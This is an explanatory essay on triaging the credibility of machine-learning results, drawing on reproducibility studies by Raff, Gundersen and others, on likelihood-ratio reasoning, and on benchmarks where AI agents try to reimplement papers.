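# How readers judge whether an empirical machine-learning result can be trusted

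## What a reader is judging, and which signs are available

Machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples, has a mostly experimental literature. In a typical paper, researchers propose a method, run it on a benchmark (a public set of problems with known answers) and report a higher score than earlier methods reached. Readers usually see that score before anyone outside the research group has checked it, and a full check can take weeks of work and a lot of computing time. They therefore rely on triage, a quick judgement of how far to trust a result and whether it merits a full check. They base this judgement on signs, which are features of a paper that a reader can observe without rerunning anything.

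### A three-point gain

A hypothetical paper presents a new way of training an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories. The paper reports that the classifier labels 84% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 81% for the best earlier method.

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Validation data are examples researchers use to compare settings and choose among them, and test data are examples they hold back for the final score. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures, into 45,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The baseline is the existing method that researchers compare a new one with, here the method that scored 81%. A control is a comparison that leaves out the supposed cause to see whether the effect disappears. Here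 it might be the same classifier with the same amount of tuning but the old training procedure. The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training or test run, such as a network's starting values and the order in which it receives the examples.

Changing only the random seed can change a model's score. Coakley and Gundersen trained each of 28 combinations of image model and dataset 100 times, varying nothing but the seed. In 15 of the 28, the best run beat the worst by at least three points. That gap is between the extremes of a hundred runs, so it doesn't by itself discredit the invented paper. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points in only one combination, so for most of them two ordinary runs would seldom differ by three points by luck. Luck is a more likely explanation when authors try many seeds and compare their best run with a single run of the baseline.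 The variation also depends heavily on the model and dataset. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 varied by about one point over its hundred runs, while a 56-layer network of the same family varied by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with more categories. The size of the test set matters too. One dataset in the study had only 420 test images, so a three-point difference in accuracy there amounts to about 13 images.

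Luck is only one possible explanation for the gain. The authors may have spent weeks tuning their own method and copied the baseline's 81% from an older paper. Jessica Hullman, in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, points out that authors have an incentive to do this, since they benefit when the baseline looks bad. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) lists selective tuning and weak baselines among 41 design choices that can lead to a false conclusion. The gain may also come from a bug or from leakage, which means that the model received information in training that it would not have in real use. Or the gain may be real on this benchmark but not appear on any other data.

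### Three meanings of "holds up"

These suspicions call for different checks. A rerun repeats the experiment with the original code and data. An independent reproduction obtains the reported result with new code written from the paper's description. A replication tests the same claim on new data, new models or new subjects. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions and calls them methods, results and inferential reproducibility.

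Machine-learning researchers have never agreed on what terms such as "reproducible" and "replicable" mean. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers presented as being about reproducibility or its near-synonyms, and sorted them into eight topics. They use "replicability" for work with new code, new data or both. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on a programme run by NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, uses "replicable" for new data with the same analysis, and "robust" for work that holds up when reimplemented on the old data. A reader who learns that someone "reproduced" a result therefore still has to find out what that person did.

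A paper's result can pass a rerun and still fail a replication. Bouthillier and colleagues describe how this happens in ordinary practice. A researcher trains several networks and ranks them by test accuracy, then trains them again and finds that a different network wins because the random seed wasn't fixed. Researchers usually respond by fixing the seed. Every rerun then produces the same winner, but that network may have won only because of the seed chosen. To test how stable such rankings are, Bouthillier and colleagues trained ten image networks with ten seeds each on six datasets. The order of the networks changed greatly from one trial to the next on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but was much steadier on CIFAR-100. Researchers would have to train each network several times to know which case applied.

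The invented paper could have the same problem. If near-copies of some test photographs are in the training data, every rerun of the released code will produce the same inflated 84%. If the baseline was badly tuned, rerunning it will still produce 81%. Even an independent reproduction may not help much, because a second team that uses the same split of the photographs will have the same near-copies in its training data.

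Readers disagree more about what a failed rerun means. Hullman argued that if a paper's performance claims fail on the original data, there is no reason to investigate whether they hold on other data. A commenter who works between psychology and linguistics replied that the two questions seemed unrelated, because failing to regenerate published statistics from the original data had not helped them judge whether the finding would replicate. Another commenter had often found good ideas in papers whose numbers could not be reproduced, and blamed poor software practice, proprietary data and differences in computing. Knowing why a rerun failed mostly resolves the disagreement. The claim loses its support if the rerun shows the baseline winning, but code that crashes on a newer machine provides no evidence for or against it.

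Whether an attempt to reproduce a result succeeds also depends on the person or program making it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could recover one chosen result from each of 100 papers. The best success rate was 41% when the authors had released code, data and the trained model, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code. These rates measure how well the agents did, so they don't show how many of the papers are right. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, and the most common agent error was to write out the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

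### From "troubling trends" to nine patterns

Complaints about how AI researchers report their work go back at least to 1976, when Drew McDermott accused the field of abandoning self-discipline. In the best-known modern version, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt described four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify where a gain came from, using mathematics to impress, and choosing words that suggest more than the experiment supports.

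The concern with the three-point paper is that it may not identify the source of its gain. Suppose the training procedure, the size of the network and the length of the search for good settings all changed at once. An ablation study would remove the changes one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Without one, the three points may have come from the longer search. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a similar case in language modelling, where a series of advances credited to new network designs turned out to come from better tuning. When the designs were tuned equally, one hardly modified since 1997 performed best.

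They also give a counterexample to their own advice. The paper that made deep learning famous in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and later work found several of them unnecessary. But its main result was large and real, and waiting for the missing experiments might not have been worth the delay. So a missing ablation is much more reason to doubt the explanation for a gain than to doubt the gain itself.

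In a more recent list, *Nine ways a paper tells you it won't reproduce* (July 2026), Vadaliya, an application support engineer and doctoral candidate, described nine patterns that kept turning up in a year of reviewing for engineering and computing journals. Because peer review is confidential, the list rests on published literature and a small pilot on public papers. It does not include a count of how often each fault appears in papers that turn out to be sound. The examples below apply the patterns to the invented paper.

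| Pattern | How it might look in the three-point paper | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Results that contradict each other | The abstract has a gain of 3.0 points, the table 2.1 | Editing |
| Incomplete description of the method | No learning rate, no account of how the authors split the photographs | Editing |
| A single run without any spread | One number for each method | A new experiment |
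| Circular evaluation | An earlier version of the same classifier supplied the "correct" labels | A new experiment |
| Leakage | Near-identical photographs in training and test data | A new experiment |
| Weak or uncontrolled baselines | The 81% comes from a paper that used different data | A new experiment |
| Misused metric | Plain accuracy, when four photographs in five show the same category | Depends on the case |
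| Overclaiming | "Improves image recognition", on the strength of one dataset | Editing |
| Missing code or data | "Available on request" | Depositing what exists |

The last column follows the distinction Vadaliya thinks most important, between cosmetic faults, which an honest author can fix by editing the manuscript or depositing existing files, and structural faults, which can be fixed only by running the study again. Vadaliya does not say which kind of fault a misused metric is. Researchers who kept their classifier's predictions can compute a better measure in an afternoon, but if they tuned the method to the wrong measure, they have to start over.

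Vadaliya separates structural faults from cosmetic ones mainly to help reviewers tell authors whether they want a clarification or new runs. The distinction also helps readers decide what to believe, because structural faults bear directly on whether a claim is true, while many cosmetic faults make the claim harder to check. The two kinds are not always as distinct as their names suggest. A mismatch between the abstract and a table may be a typing error, or it may come from a muddled analysis. In the second case, an author who quietly makes the numbers agree removes evidence of the problem without correcting the analysis.

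Reported scores can also show signs of a problem. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter recommends looking for results that are too good. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (2025), he describes a student whose simple model scored 100% on a difficult task. The cause was probably contamination, a kind of leakage in which the benchmark's questions or answers were in a language model's training data. In another case, two systems had identical scores, which led Reiter's group to find a bug in how the software prepared the outputs for evaluation.

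Even careful reading won't catch every fault. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes faults in the code that can't be seen in the paper, such as training on test data or dropping difficult examples from the evaluation.

### How much a sign should change a reader's mind

*Credibility of preprints* (Soderberg, Errington and Nosek, 2020) surveyed 3,759 researchers from many disciplines, over a third of them social scientists. It asked about 19 kinds of information that might accompany a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. A majority rated eight of them very or extremely important. Seven of the eight concerned either openness, such as links to data, or independent checks of the authors' claims; the eighth was conflicts of interest. Respondents gave less weight to information about the authors, and most gave little weight to simple endorsements or anonymous comments.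 These are stated preferences, and a cue that researchers value may still fail to separate sound papers from unsound ones.

Whether it does separate them is a matter of arithmetic. The rule for revising a belief in the light of a sign is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds, set before the reader knows anything about the particular result, come from the base rate, which is the share of comparable results that hold up. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the sign appears in papers that hold up as in papers that do not.

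Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 papers like the three-point one are sound, meaning their claims hold on new data, and that 30 of the 60 sound papers and 8 of the 40 unsound ones report several seeds with their spread. The prior odds that a paper is sound are 60 to 40, or 1.5. This sign appears in 50% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.5, so seeing it raises the odds to 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, a probability of about 79%. Counting gives the same answer, because 30 of the 38 papers with the sign are sound. Of the 62 papers without it, 30 are sound, so its absence lowers the probability from 60% to about 48%.

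A reassuring sign is useless if it is equally common in both groups. If 90% of each group has a confident abstract, the sign appears in 54 sound papers and 36 unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, and 54 out of 90 is 60%, the same as the reader's starting estimate. Warning signs can be useless for the same reason. When Reiter and colleagues tried to reproduce experiments from five papers, they found bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in all five. If nearly every paper contains some error, the reader learns little about a particular paper by finding one, and has to ask whether that error could have produced the result.

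The ratio also depends on what the reader means by "holds up". Released code makes a rerun far more likely to succeed, almost by definition, but it may be much weaker evidence that the claim is true of new data. Measured ratios are scarce in machine learning (Edward Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers is one of the few sources), so readers usually guess them.

Readers also tend to count the same evidence more than once. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs is valid only if the signs occur independently of one another among sound papers and also among unsound ones. Careful authors are likely to report the spread over seeds, release their code and list their settings, so these signs tend to occur together. A reader who gives each a ratio of 2.5 and multiplies them gets nearly 16, which may be far too high because all three signs may mostly reflect the same carefulness.

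## The 255 papers that Edward Raff tried to reimplement

Over about eight years, Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to write his own working versions of algorithms from papers. Many of them ended up in JSAT, his open-source machine-learning library. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) analyzes his notes on 255 papers dating from 1984 to 2017, of which he reproduced 162 (63.5%). He recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether they were associated with successful reproduction. Researchers had argued for years about what makes a paper reproducible, mostly from intuition. Readers can use Raff's counts to calculate likelihood ratios instead of guessing them, although the ratios need careful interpretation.

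### What counted as a success

Raff tried to reproduce each paper independently, writing all the code himself from the paper's text and the earlier work it cited, without looking at the authors' code. He counted an attempt as a success if he could confirm at least 75% of the paper's claims. He left out papers whose code he had already looked at and papers by people he knew.

In an essay for The Gradient the following year, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff explained why he ignored the authors' code. A paper is supposed to contain the scientific content of the work, so if nobody can get the result without the code, the paper has probably left out something important. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, give the example of word2vec, a widely used method for representing words as lists of numbers. For six years, nobody publicly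 documented that the word2vec paper and the released code follow different steps. Researchers who ran the code got useful results and had no reason to notice.

The 75% rule is less exact than it looks. In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper in 2019, two of the three reviewers asked what counted as confirming a claim. One asked whether Raff had to come close to the reported score or only beat the same competitors. The distinction hardly matters for a claim that one algorithm is a hundred times faster than another, but it matters a lot for the invented classifier with its three-point gain. A reimplementation that scored 82.5% would still beat the 81% baseline, but by only half the reported margin.

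Raff regards 63.5% as a lower bound, because specialists might have succeeded where he failed. But the figure could also be too high. He left out papers whose code he had seen, and people often open the authors' code when they can't reimplement a paper from its text, so he may have removed some of the hardest cases.

### Ten features that went with success

Ten of the 26 features had a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had nothing to do with success. Hyperparameters, in the fourth row below, are settings that researchers choose themselves, such as how fast a network learns. Pseudo-code is an outline of a program, written for people to read.

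| Feature | Direction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Papers that needed fewer readings succeeded more often | below 0.001 |
| Reply from the authors | Far more success when they answered questions | below 0.001 |
| Theory or experiment | Mainly theoretical papers did worse; mixed papers did as well as experimental ones | below 0.001 |
| Hyperparameters | More success when the paper specified them | below 0.001 |
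| Difficulty of the algorithm | Easier algorithms did better | below 0.001 |
| Computing needed | Success varied with the kind of machine required | below 0.001 |
| Pseudo-code | Brief lists of steps did worse than detailed pseudo-code or none | below 0.001 |
| Main topic | Success varied by topic; Raff reproduced no Bayesian or fairness papers | below 0.001 |
| Equations per page | Fewer equations, more success | 0.004 |
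| Tables per page | More tables, more success | 0.010 |

The pseudo-code result surprised Raff most. He had expected detailed pseudo-code to help, but papers without any did just as well, presumably because clear prose can also describe a procedure. Papers did badly when they gave a short list of steps that each referred to another part of the paper, because he had to keep jumping back and forth. Hicsonmez and colleagues summarize his readability finding as a matter of "clear implementation details and informative pseudocode", which doesn't fit well with how papers without pseudo-code did.

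With 26 tests, some features will look important by luck. If none of them mattered, Raff could still expect 26 × 0.05 = 1.3 to pass. If the tests were independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 26 ≈ 0.0019.

This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Eight of the ten features still pass, but equations (p = 0.004) and tables (p = 0.010) do not.

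The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient than the strict Bonferroni correction and gives a different answer. It limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the ninth with 0.05 × 9/26 ≈ 0.017 and the tenth with 0.05 × 10/26 ≈ 0.019. Equations and tables both pass. It seems fair to treat them as weak hints, but it would be silly to distrust a paper for having many equations.

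Raff also tested whether the data were available and reported a p-value of 0.558 in an appendix, but left this feature out of the main table. Including it brings the number of tests to 27 and lowers the threshold to 0.00185, which doesn't change the results. Two years later, he listed the p-value for the same 2019 result as below 0.005, although the text of that paper describes data availability as having no significant effect. The lower value is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect any of the ten features.

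### What made no detectable difference

Raff found no significant relationship for the other 16 features. They include the year of publication, the venue and its type, the number of authors, the length of the paper, the number of references, whether it had an appendix, and whether the authors had released their code. Worked toy examples didn't help either, which puzzled him, since he had often used them to debug his own programs.

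A sample of 255 papers is too small to reliably detect small effects, so these results don't show that the features have no effect. If exactly half of the papers had a feature, the success rates of the two halves would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the p-value to fall below 0.05, given the overall success rate of 63.5%. The true gap would have to be about 17 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most real features split the papers less evenly, which makes their effects even harder to detect. Raff would probably have missed a useful effect, such as an appendix raising the success rate by five points.

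### Readability and the problem of hindsight

Readability had by far the strongest relationship with successful reproduction. The last column below gives each rating's likelihood ratio, calculated from the 162 papers Raff reproduced and the 93 he did not.

| Readability | Reproduced | Success rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 45 of 45 | 100% | No failures to divide by |
| Good | 70 of 78 | 90% | 5.0 |
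| Ok | 33 of 57 | 58% | 0.8 |
| Low | 14 of 75 | 19% | 0.13 |

Raff succeeded with 162 of the 255 papers and failed with 93, so the odds of success for a paper picked at random are 1.74. A readability rating of "good" multiplies these odds by 5.0, to 8.7, which is a probability of 90%. A rating of "low" brings the probability down to 19%. If readers could get these ratings by skimming a paper, readability would be a very good sign.

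Raff's readability rating contains part of the outcome it is supposed to predict, because it depended on how many times he had to read a paper in order to implement it. He would reread a paper he was struggling to implement, so failure itself lowered the rating. A paper he could implement after very little reading is more or less by definition one he could implement, which makes his success with 45 out of 45 such papers much less impressive. The rating surely also reflects the quality of the writing to some extent.

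Raff also recorded whether each paper looked intimidating, which a reader can judge at a glance. This had no detectable relationship with whether the reimplementation succeeded (p = 0.829). His best predictor was the rating that drew on the whole experience of implementing the paper. A reader who wants more than a first impression but doesn't want to implement the paper could read the method section once and try to write out the whole procedure. Any gaps would show where the paper is unclear. Nobody has measured how well this predicts success, though, and the ratios in the table don't apply to it.

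### When authors write back

Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors didn't (4%).

Hicsonmez and colleagues report this as reproducibility rising to 85% when the authors help, right after giving the overall figure of 63.5%. The 85% should be compared with the 4% among similar papers whose authors didn't reply, because these 50 papers weren't typical of the collection. Raff wrote to people when he had questions about how to get their results, and he succeeded with 23 of the 50 (46%), compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%). A reader who compares the 85% with the 63.5% could easily conclude, wrongly, that help adds about 20 points.

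That gap is large, and it is hard to say how much of it the replies caused. Some of them must have supplied a missing setting or step. But authors who still have their notes and are confident in their results may also be more willing to answer, and Raff may have persisted longer with a paper when an author was helping him. Which authors replied wasn't random, so the data can't separate these explanations. This matters less for triage than for a theory of why papers fail, because a reply can be informative whatever the reason for it. However, a reader has to email the authors and wait for an answer.

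### One person's papers

Raff made every attempt in the study himself. He failed to reproduce any of the Bayesian and fairness papers he tried, but he thinks this reflects his background and doesn't conclude that those fields are irreproducible. The difficulty ratings likewise record what was difficult for him, and the effect of computing needs partly reflects the limited hardware available to one person.

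Raff's choice of papers was personal too, as he writes in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) that he picked many of them out of interest. He reused the 255 papers there and found that the reproducible ones had higher citation rates, but citation rates don't help someone reading a paper in the week it comes out. The collection also can't supply a base rate for machine learning in general, because it stops in 2017, before large language models, and probably leans towards algorithms that one person would want in a software library.

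Nobody can easily check the individual verdicts either. Raff removed the titles from *Quantifying Independently Reproducible ML* (2019), his public release of the data, because he didn't want a single failed attempt to be taken as a judgement on a paper. This was considerate to the authors, but they can't point out an equation he misread.

Raff tested whether he could obtain the results a paper reported, and a paper can pass that test even if its baseline was badly tuned. This limit would remain even if a hundred people had attempted the reproductions. Raff acknowledges it and cites a study by Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach of 18 papers on neural recommendation systems, programs that suggest products or films. They could reproduce seven of the papers with reasonable effort, and better-tuned older methods beat six of those seven.

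### From whether to how long

One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested reporting how long each reimplementation took. This led to a second paper, Raff (2021), *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*. Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers study the time until an event such as death. Here the event is a successful reproduction, so a shorter survival time means that Raff reproduced the paper sooner. The method treats a paper he failed to reproduce as one he had not reproduced yet.

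Raff took start dates from his reading records and end dates from the history of his code on GitHub, a site for storing software. This gave times for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days, but a few took years, which raised the mean to 218.8. He assumed that he had spent at least 218.8 days on every failure. He dropped the 72 successes without times, so failures make up 93 of the 183 papers in the new analysis, or 51%, compared with 36% in the original.

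He then fitted a Cox model, in which

rate of success on day *t* = baseline rate on day *t* × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Each *x* is a feature of the paper, and each β measures how much that feature speeds up or slows down success after adjusting for the other features. "Excellent" readability multiplied the rate of success by 4.46 and "good" by 2.70, while "low" readability divided it by 3.70. This rate concerns the chance of finishing on a given day if the work isn't finished yet. Raff describes the figures as changes in reproduction time, but 4.46 doesn't mean the job takes 4.46 times fewer days.

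The results for several features changed in the joint model. Readability and pseudo-code still had p-values below 0.005, and the theory-or-experiment label and algorithm difficulty had p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. But specifying hyperparameters, which had a clear association with reproducibility in 2019, now had a p-value of 0.49, with equations at 0.74 and tables at 0.86. One plausible reason is that clearly written papers also tend to list their settings, so when Raff tested hyperparameters alone, the result included the effects of other features that go with them. Multiplying likelihood ratios for such related features risks counting the same evidence twice. The joint model doesn't show that hyperparameters are unimportant, though, because it used fewer papers and Raff warns that a technical adjustment made its p-values inexact.

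Papers without pseudo-code were now reproduced at about twice the baseline rate, and those with brief lists of steps at about half the baseline rate. A more flexible version of the model, built from decision trees, showed further differences. Papers with many graphs took longer to reproduce, although the number of graphs had made no difference to whether he succeeded. Having some equations, up to about five a page, was better than having none. Reproduction times also appeared to rise for papers from 2005 onwards, whereas the 2019 study had found no trend in success and the simpler Cox model had found no effect of publication year.

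The tree model put pairs of papers in the right order 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the simpler model and 50% for guessing. Raff seems to have tuned the tree model on the same score that he reports, so 80% may be a little too high. The second study doesn't independently confirm the first, because both use the same reproducer, papers and ratings. Raff failed to reimplement 61 of the 75 papers with low readability, so the slow rate for that group comes mostly from the assumption about failed attempts and from at most 14 measured times. The times are in calendar days, which would include any months when he was busy with something else.

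### What a reader can check before starting

Readers can use a few of the findings before writing any code. The most practical is to check whether the paper lists its hyperparameters, which takes minutes. If it doesn't, the method is harder to reimplement because the reader has to search for the settings. A method described only as a list of steps, each referring the reader elsewhere, is a warning sign in both studies. So is a mainly theoretical paper, at least for someone who wants to run the method rather than understand it. Readers can also ask whether they know the topic and have the necessary hardware, though this helps them judge their own chances of success more than the paper.

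All of these signs help readers judge whether someone can rebuild the method from the text, but they are much less useful for judging whether the claim holds on new data.

### What later studies measured

Raff hoped others would repeat the exercise with many participants, and calculated that 125 people working for eight years would amount to a thousand years of effort. By 2024, Raff and colleagues could name only a few smaller attempts, and they called this kind of work "highly understudied".

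Some researchers score papers without reimplementing them. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) gave papers on predicting software bugs a reproducibility score and compared the top third with the bottom third. Twenty journal papers were in the top third and 7 in the bottom third, compared with 14 and 23 conference papers. The odds of being in the top third rather than the bottom were therefore 4.7 times as high for journal papers (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 13.9). Raff found no effect of venue type, but he measured whether he could get a method to work, and a paper with a higher score is not necessarily easier to reimplement.

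Others now give the reimplementation to AI agents, which avoids the eight years of labour but makes the agents' own weaknesses a possible cause of failure. *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), uses a design close to Raff's. Their agents received the original data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, but never saw the papers, their code or their results. Humans had already verified that the papers were reproducible, so any failure had to come from the agent system or from an inadequate description. The agents largely recovered the published results, and their failures came from both causes. In *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), where models had to implement algorithms from research papers, every model produced correctly working code in fewer than 40% of cases, and many failures came from missing or inconsistent descriptions. This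 supports Raff's emphasis on the text without relying on his ratings.

Salunkhe and colleagues had four agents each try to reimplement 33 machine-learning papers that had no released code. Only 13 of the 132 attempts succeeded, and unchecked code was the main fault in 38. In 76 attempts across their full set of 100 papers, an agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a number too far from the published one. No human had reproduced those papers on the same machines, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper caused the difference.

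## Released code and data: thirty AI studies and two audits of NeurIPS papers

Raff never opened the authors' code, so his results don't show how much using it helps. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, began studying that question by counting what authors disclose. In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) checked 400 papers from two AI conferences for 16 items that would help someone repeat the work, including the training data, the hardware and the code. None of the 325 papers with experiments had all 16 items, and on average they had about a quarter of them. Gundersen and Kjensmo concluded that most results at these conferences were irreproducible, although they hadn't tried to reproduce any.

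In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff objected that this approach defines reproducibility by a list of features without evidence that the features matter. The objection was fair, because some items tested little more than wording. For example, a paper got credit for a research question only if it explicitly named one.

### Thirty highly cited papers

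In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) set out to reproduce the results of the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get, which left 22. The team looked for code in each paper, through Google and on the authors' web pages. They found both code and data for seven papers and only data for the other 15.

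The researchers spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each paper and didn't contact its authors. They counted one method run on one dataset as one experiment. They considered an experiment reproduced if its numbers matched the original exactly or led to the same conclusion.

| What was available | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result | At least partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
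| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The two rows describe different checks. The team mostly reran the code when it was available, writing new code only for missing parts, but had to attempt an independent reproduction when it wasn't.

The labels also require less than their names suggest. A paper counted as a "full success" if none of the experiments the team completed failed, however few they completed. One paper with released code was a full success because the team completed one of its ten experiments and the result agreed with the original. Another paper had 68 experiments and was a partial success, though the team completed only about eight and just one agreed. The team completed every experiment for only three papers, none of which had released code.

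### A likelihood ratio of six, from 22 papers

Of the 11 papers that the team at least partly reproduced, six had released code. Of the 11 others, one had. The likelihood ratio of released code is therefore

(6/11) / (1/11) = 6.

The prior odds in this sample are even, so finding code raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Finding no code has a likelihood ratio of (5/11) / (10/11) = 0.5, which lowers the probability to 33%.

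A likelihood ratio of six would make released code one of the better signs in this field, but it rests on only seven papers with code. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if code had nothing to do with the outcome. Of the 170,544 ways to pick seven papers out of 22, 5,082 include exactly six of the 11 successes and 330 include seven, which together make up 3.2% of the total. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.06. A rough 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 0.9 to 42, so released code could be anything from useless to nearly decisive as evidence of success.

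The counts also differ between versions of the study. In the published paper, the abstract and the paper-by-paper table both list six full and five partial successes. The 2024 preprint by Gundersen and colleagues has the same numbers in its abstract, but its table lists one full success and nine partial ones. Both counts of full successes had already appeared in a talk by Gundersen (2020), *How can we know it is shoulders we stand on?*, as 3% of the 30 papers on one slide and 20% on another.

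The preprint's table seems to reserve full success for exact matches. Its only full success is the one paper whose completed experiments all came out identical. This wouldn't affect the ratio, because partial successes count too. But the table also calls one paper with code a failure, although none of its completed experiments failed. By the team's own definition that paper is a success, and the published table corrects it. So the published counts are the ones to use. Still, that one label is enough to halve the likelihood ratio, and other defensible choices move it as well:

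| How to count | Code and data | Data only | Likelihood ratio | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly reproduced, as published | 6 of 7 | 5 of 15 | 6 | 0.06 |
| The same, with the preprint's labels | 5 of 7 | 5 of 15 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Full successes only, as published | 5 of 7 | 1 of 15 | 6.7 | 0.004 |
| Without the five papers that gave no result | 6 of 7 | 5 of 10 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| Compiled programs count as released code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 13 | 2 | 0.39 |

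The third row, which looks most impressive, depends on the label that a paper could earn with one experiment out of ten. The last row covers two papers that came with only compiled programs, not source code that others could read and edit. The team sensibly classed them as papers without code, and reproduced neither. A reader who saw "code available" and didn't open the link would have counted both as papers with code, which would have made code availability a much weaker sign that a paper's results can be reproduced.

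### Why problems with the data did more damage

The team recorded 20 types of problem. Problems with data occurred mostly in papers the team couldn't reproduce, and problems with code mostly in papers it could.

| Problem | Papers with it | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset online differs from the one in the paper | 5 | 5 |
| No account of how the authors split the data | 4 | 4 |
| Authors didn't share the processed version of the data | 4 | 3 |
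| Hyperparameters missing | 6 | 2 |
| Code for the method but not for the experiments | 5 | 1 |
| Random seeds not specified | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear which version of the code the authors used | 3 | 0 |

Gundersen and colleagues conclude that documenting data matters a great deal, and documenting code much less, as long as the authors share it. This is credible because badly documented code is still a complete set of instructions, and a patient programmer can work out what it does by reading and running it. But if a dataset is missing 2,000 examples, the programmer can't work out from the rest which ones they were, and can't tell whether a different score is due to the method or the data.

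However, part of the pattern comes from how the problems get noticed. Several of the code problems, such as those with the code's version, could only appear among papers that had released code. The team reproduced six of those seven papers, and with only one failure, it was almost impossible to detect an effect of poor code documentation. The data problems may have the opposite bias. Released code often contains the commands that split and clean the data, so an unexplained split is a bigger obstacle when the code is missing too.

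The numbers are small here as well. If half of all papers fail anyway, the probability of five failures out of five is about 2%, and a result that extreme is unsurprising when there are 20 problem types to choose from. The team also fitted a model that predicted the outcome from the 20 problems and got 91% of the papers right. With 20 features, 22 papers and no held-out test data, a high score was almost certain. One of the model's three strongest predictors was a failure to specify random seeds, which predicted success, presumably because the team noticed missing seeds when they had code to look through.

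Checking for a mismatched dataset or an unexplained split takes only minutes and is still worthwhile. The mechanism is a stronger reason for concern than these counts.

### Why Raff found no effect of code

Raff's result seems to contradict the gap of 52 percentage points that Gundersen and colleagues found because the two studies measured different things. Raff tested only whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to reimplement, so he was measuring whether code release is a sign of careful authors. Gundersen and colleagues ran the code, and mostly measured how much having it helps in reproducing a result.

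Both results can be right. Raff's result makes it less likely that the gap exists only because careful authors share more. If that were the reason, some of the gap should have appeared in his 255 papers, where he had a good chance of detecting a difference of 17 points or more. The two collections have different biases, so the comparison is loose, but the simplest reading is that having the code helps a lot and that the decision to release it reveals less about the rest of the paper.

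A reader should give released code a lot of weight when deciding whether to build on a method, but less when judging whether the claim is true. Raff and Farris complain that almost all conference efforts on reproducibility concentrate on releasing code, while reviewers get little guidance on how to judge reproducibility. They don't object to releasing code itself.

The 86% figure is also not a safe guess for reruns in general. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier projects in which researchers ran released code and repeated 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies they selected. The first involved only eight language-processing papers. Highly cited papers, which many people have already tried to use, may well do better than average, and a team that counts partial successes will report a higher rate than one that doesn't.

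### When AI agents do the work

The RECLAIM benchmark allows the same comparison on papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim, and set a result that an agent had to reproduce within a given tolerance. For one paper on adapting image models, the result was an accuracy of 79.42%. They then grouped the papers by what each paper's authors had released.

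| Released by the authors | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code, public data | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Across all four agents, 60 of 268 attempts with code succeeded (22%), compared with 13 of 132 without it (10%). The agents failed on most papers even when they had everything they needed. They succeeded 2.3 times as often with code as without it, and Gundersen's team 2.6 times as often. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the overall success rates are so different.

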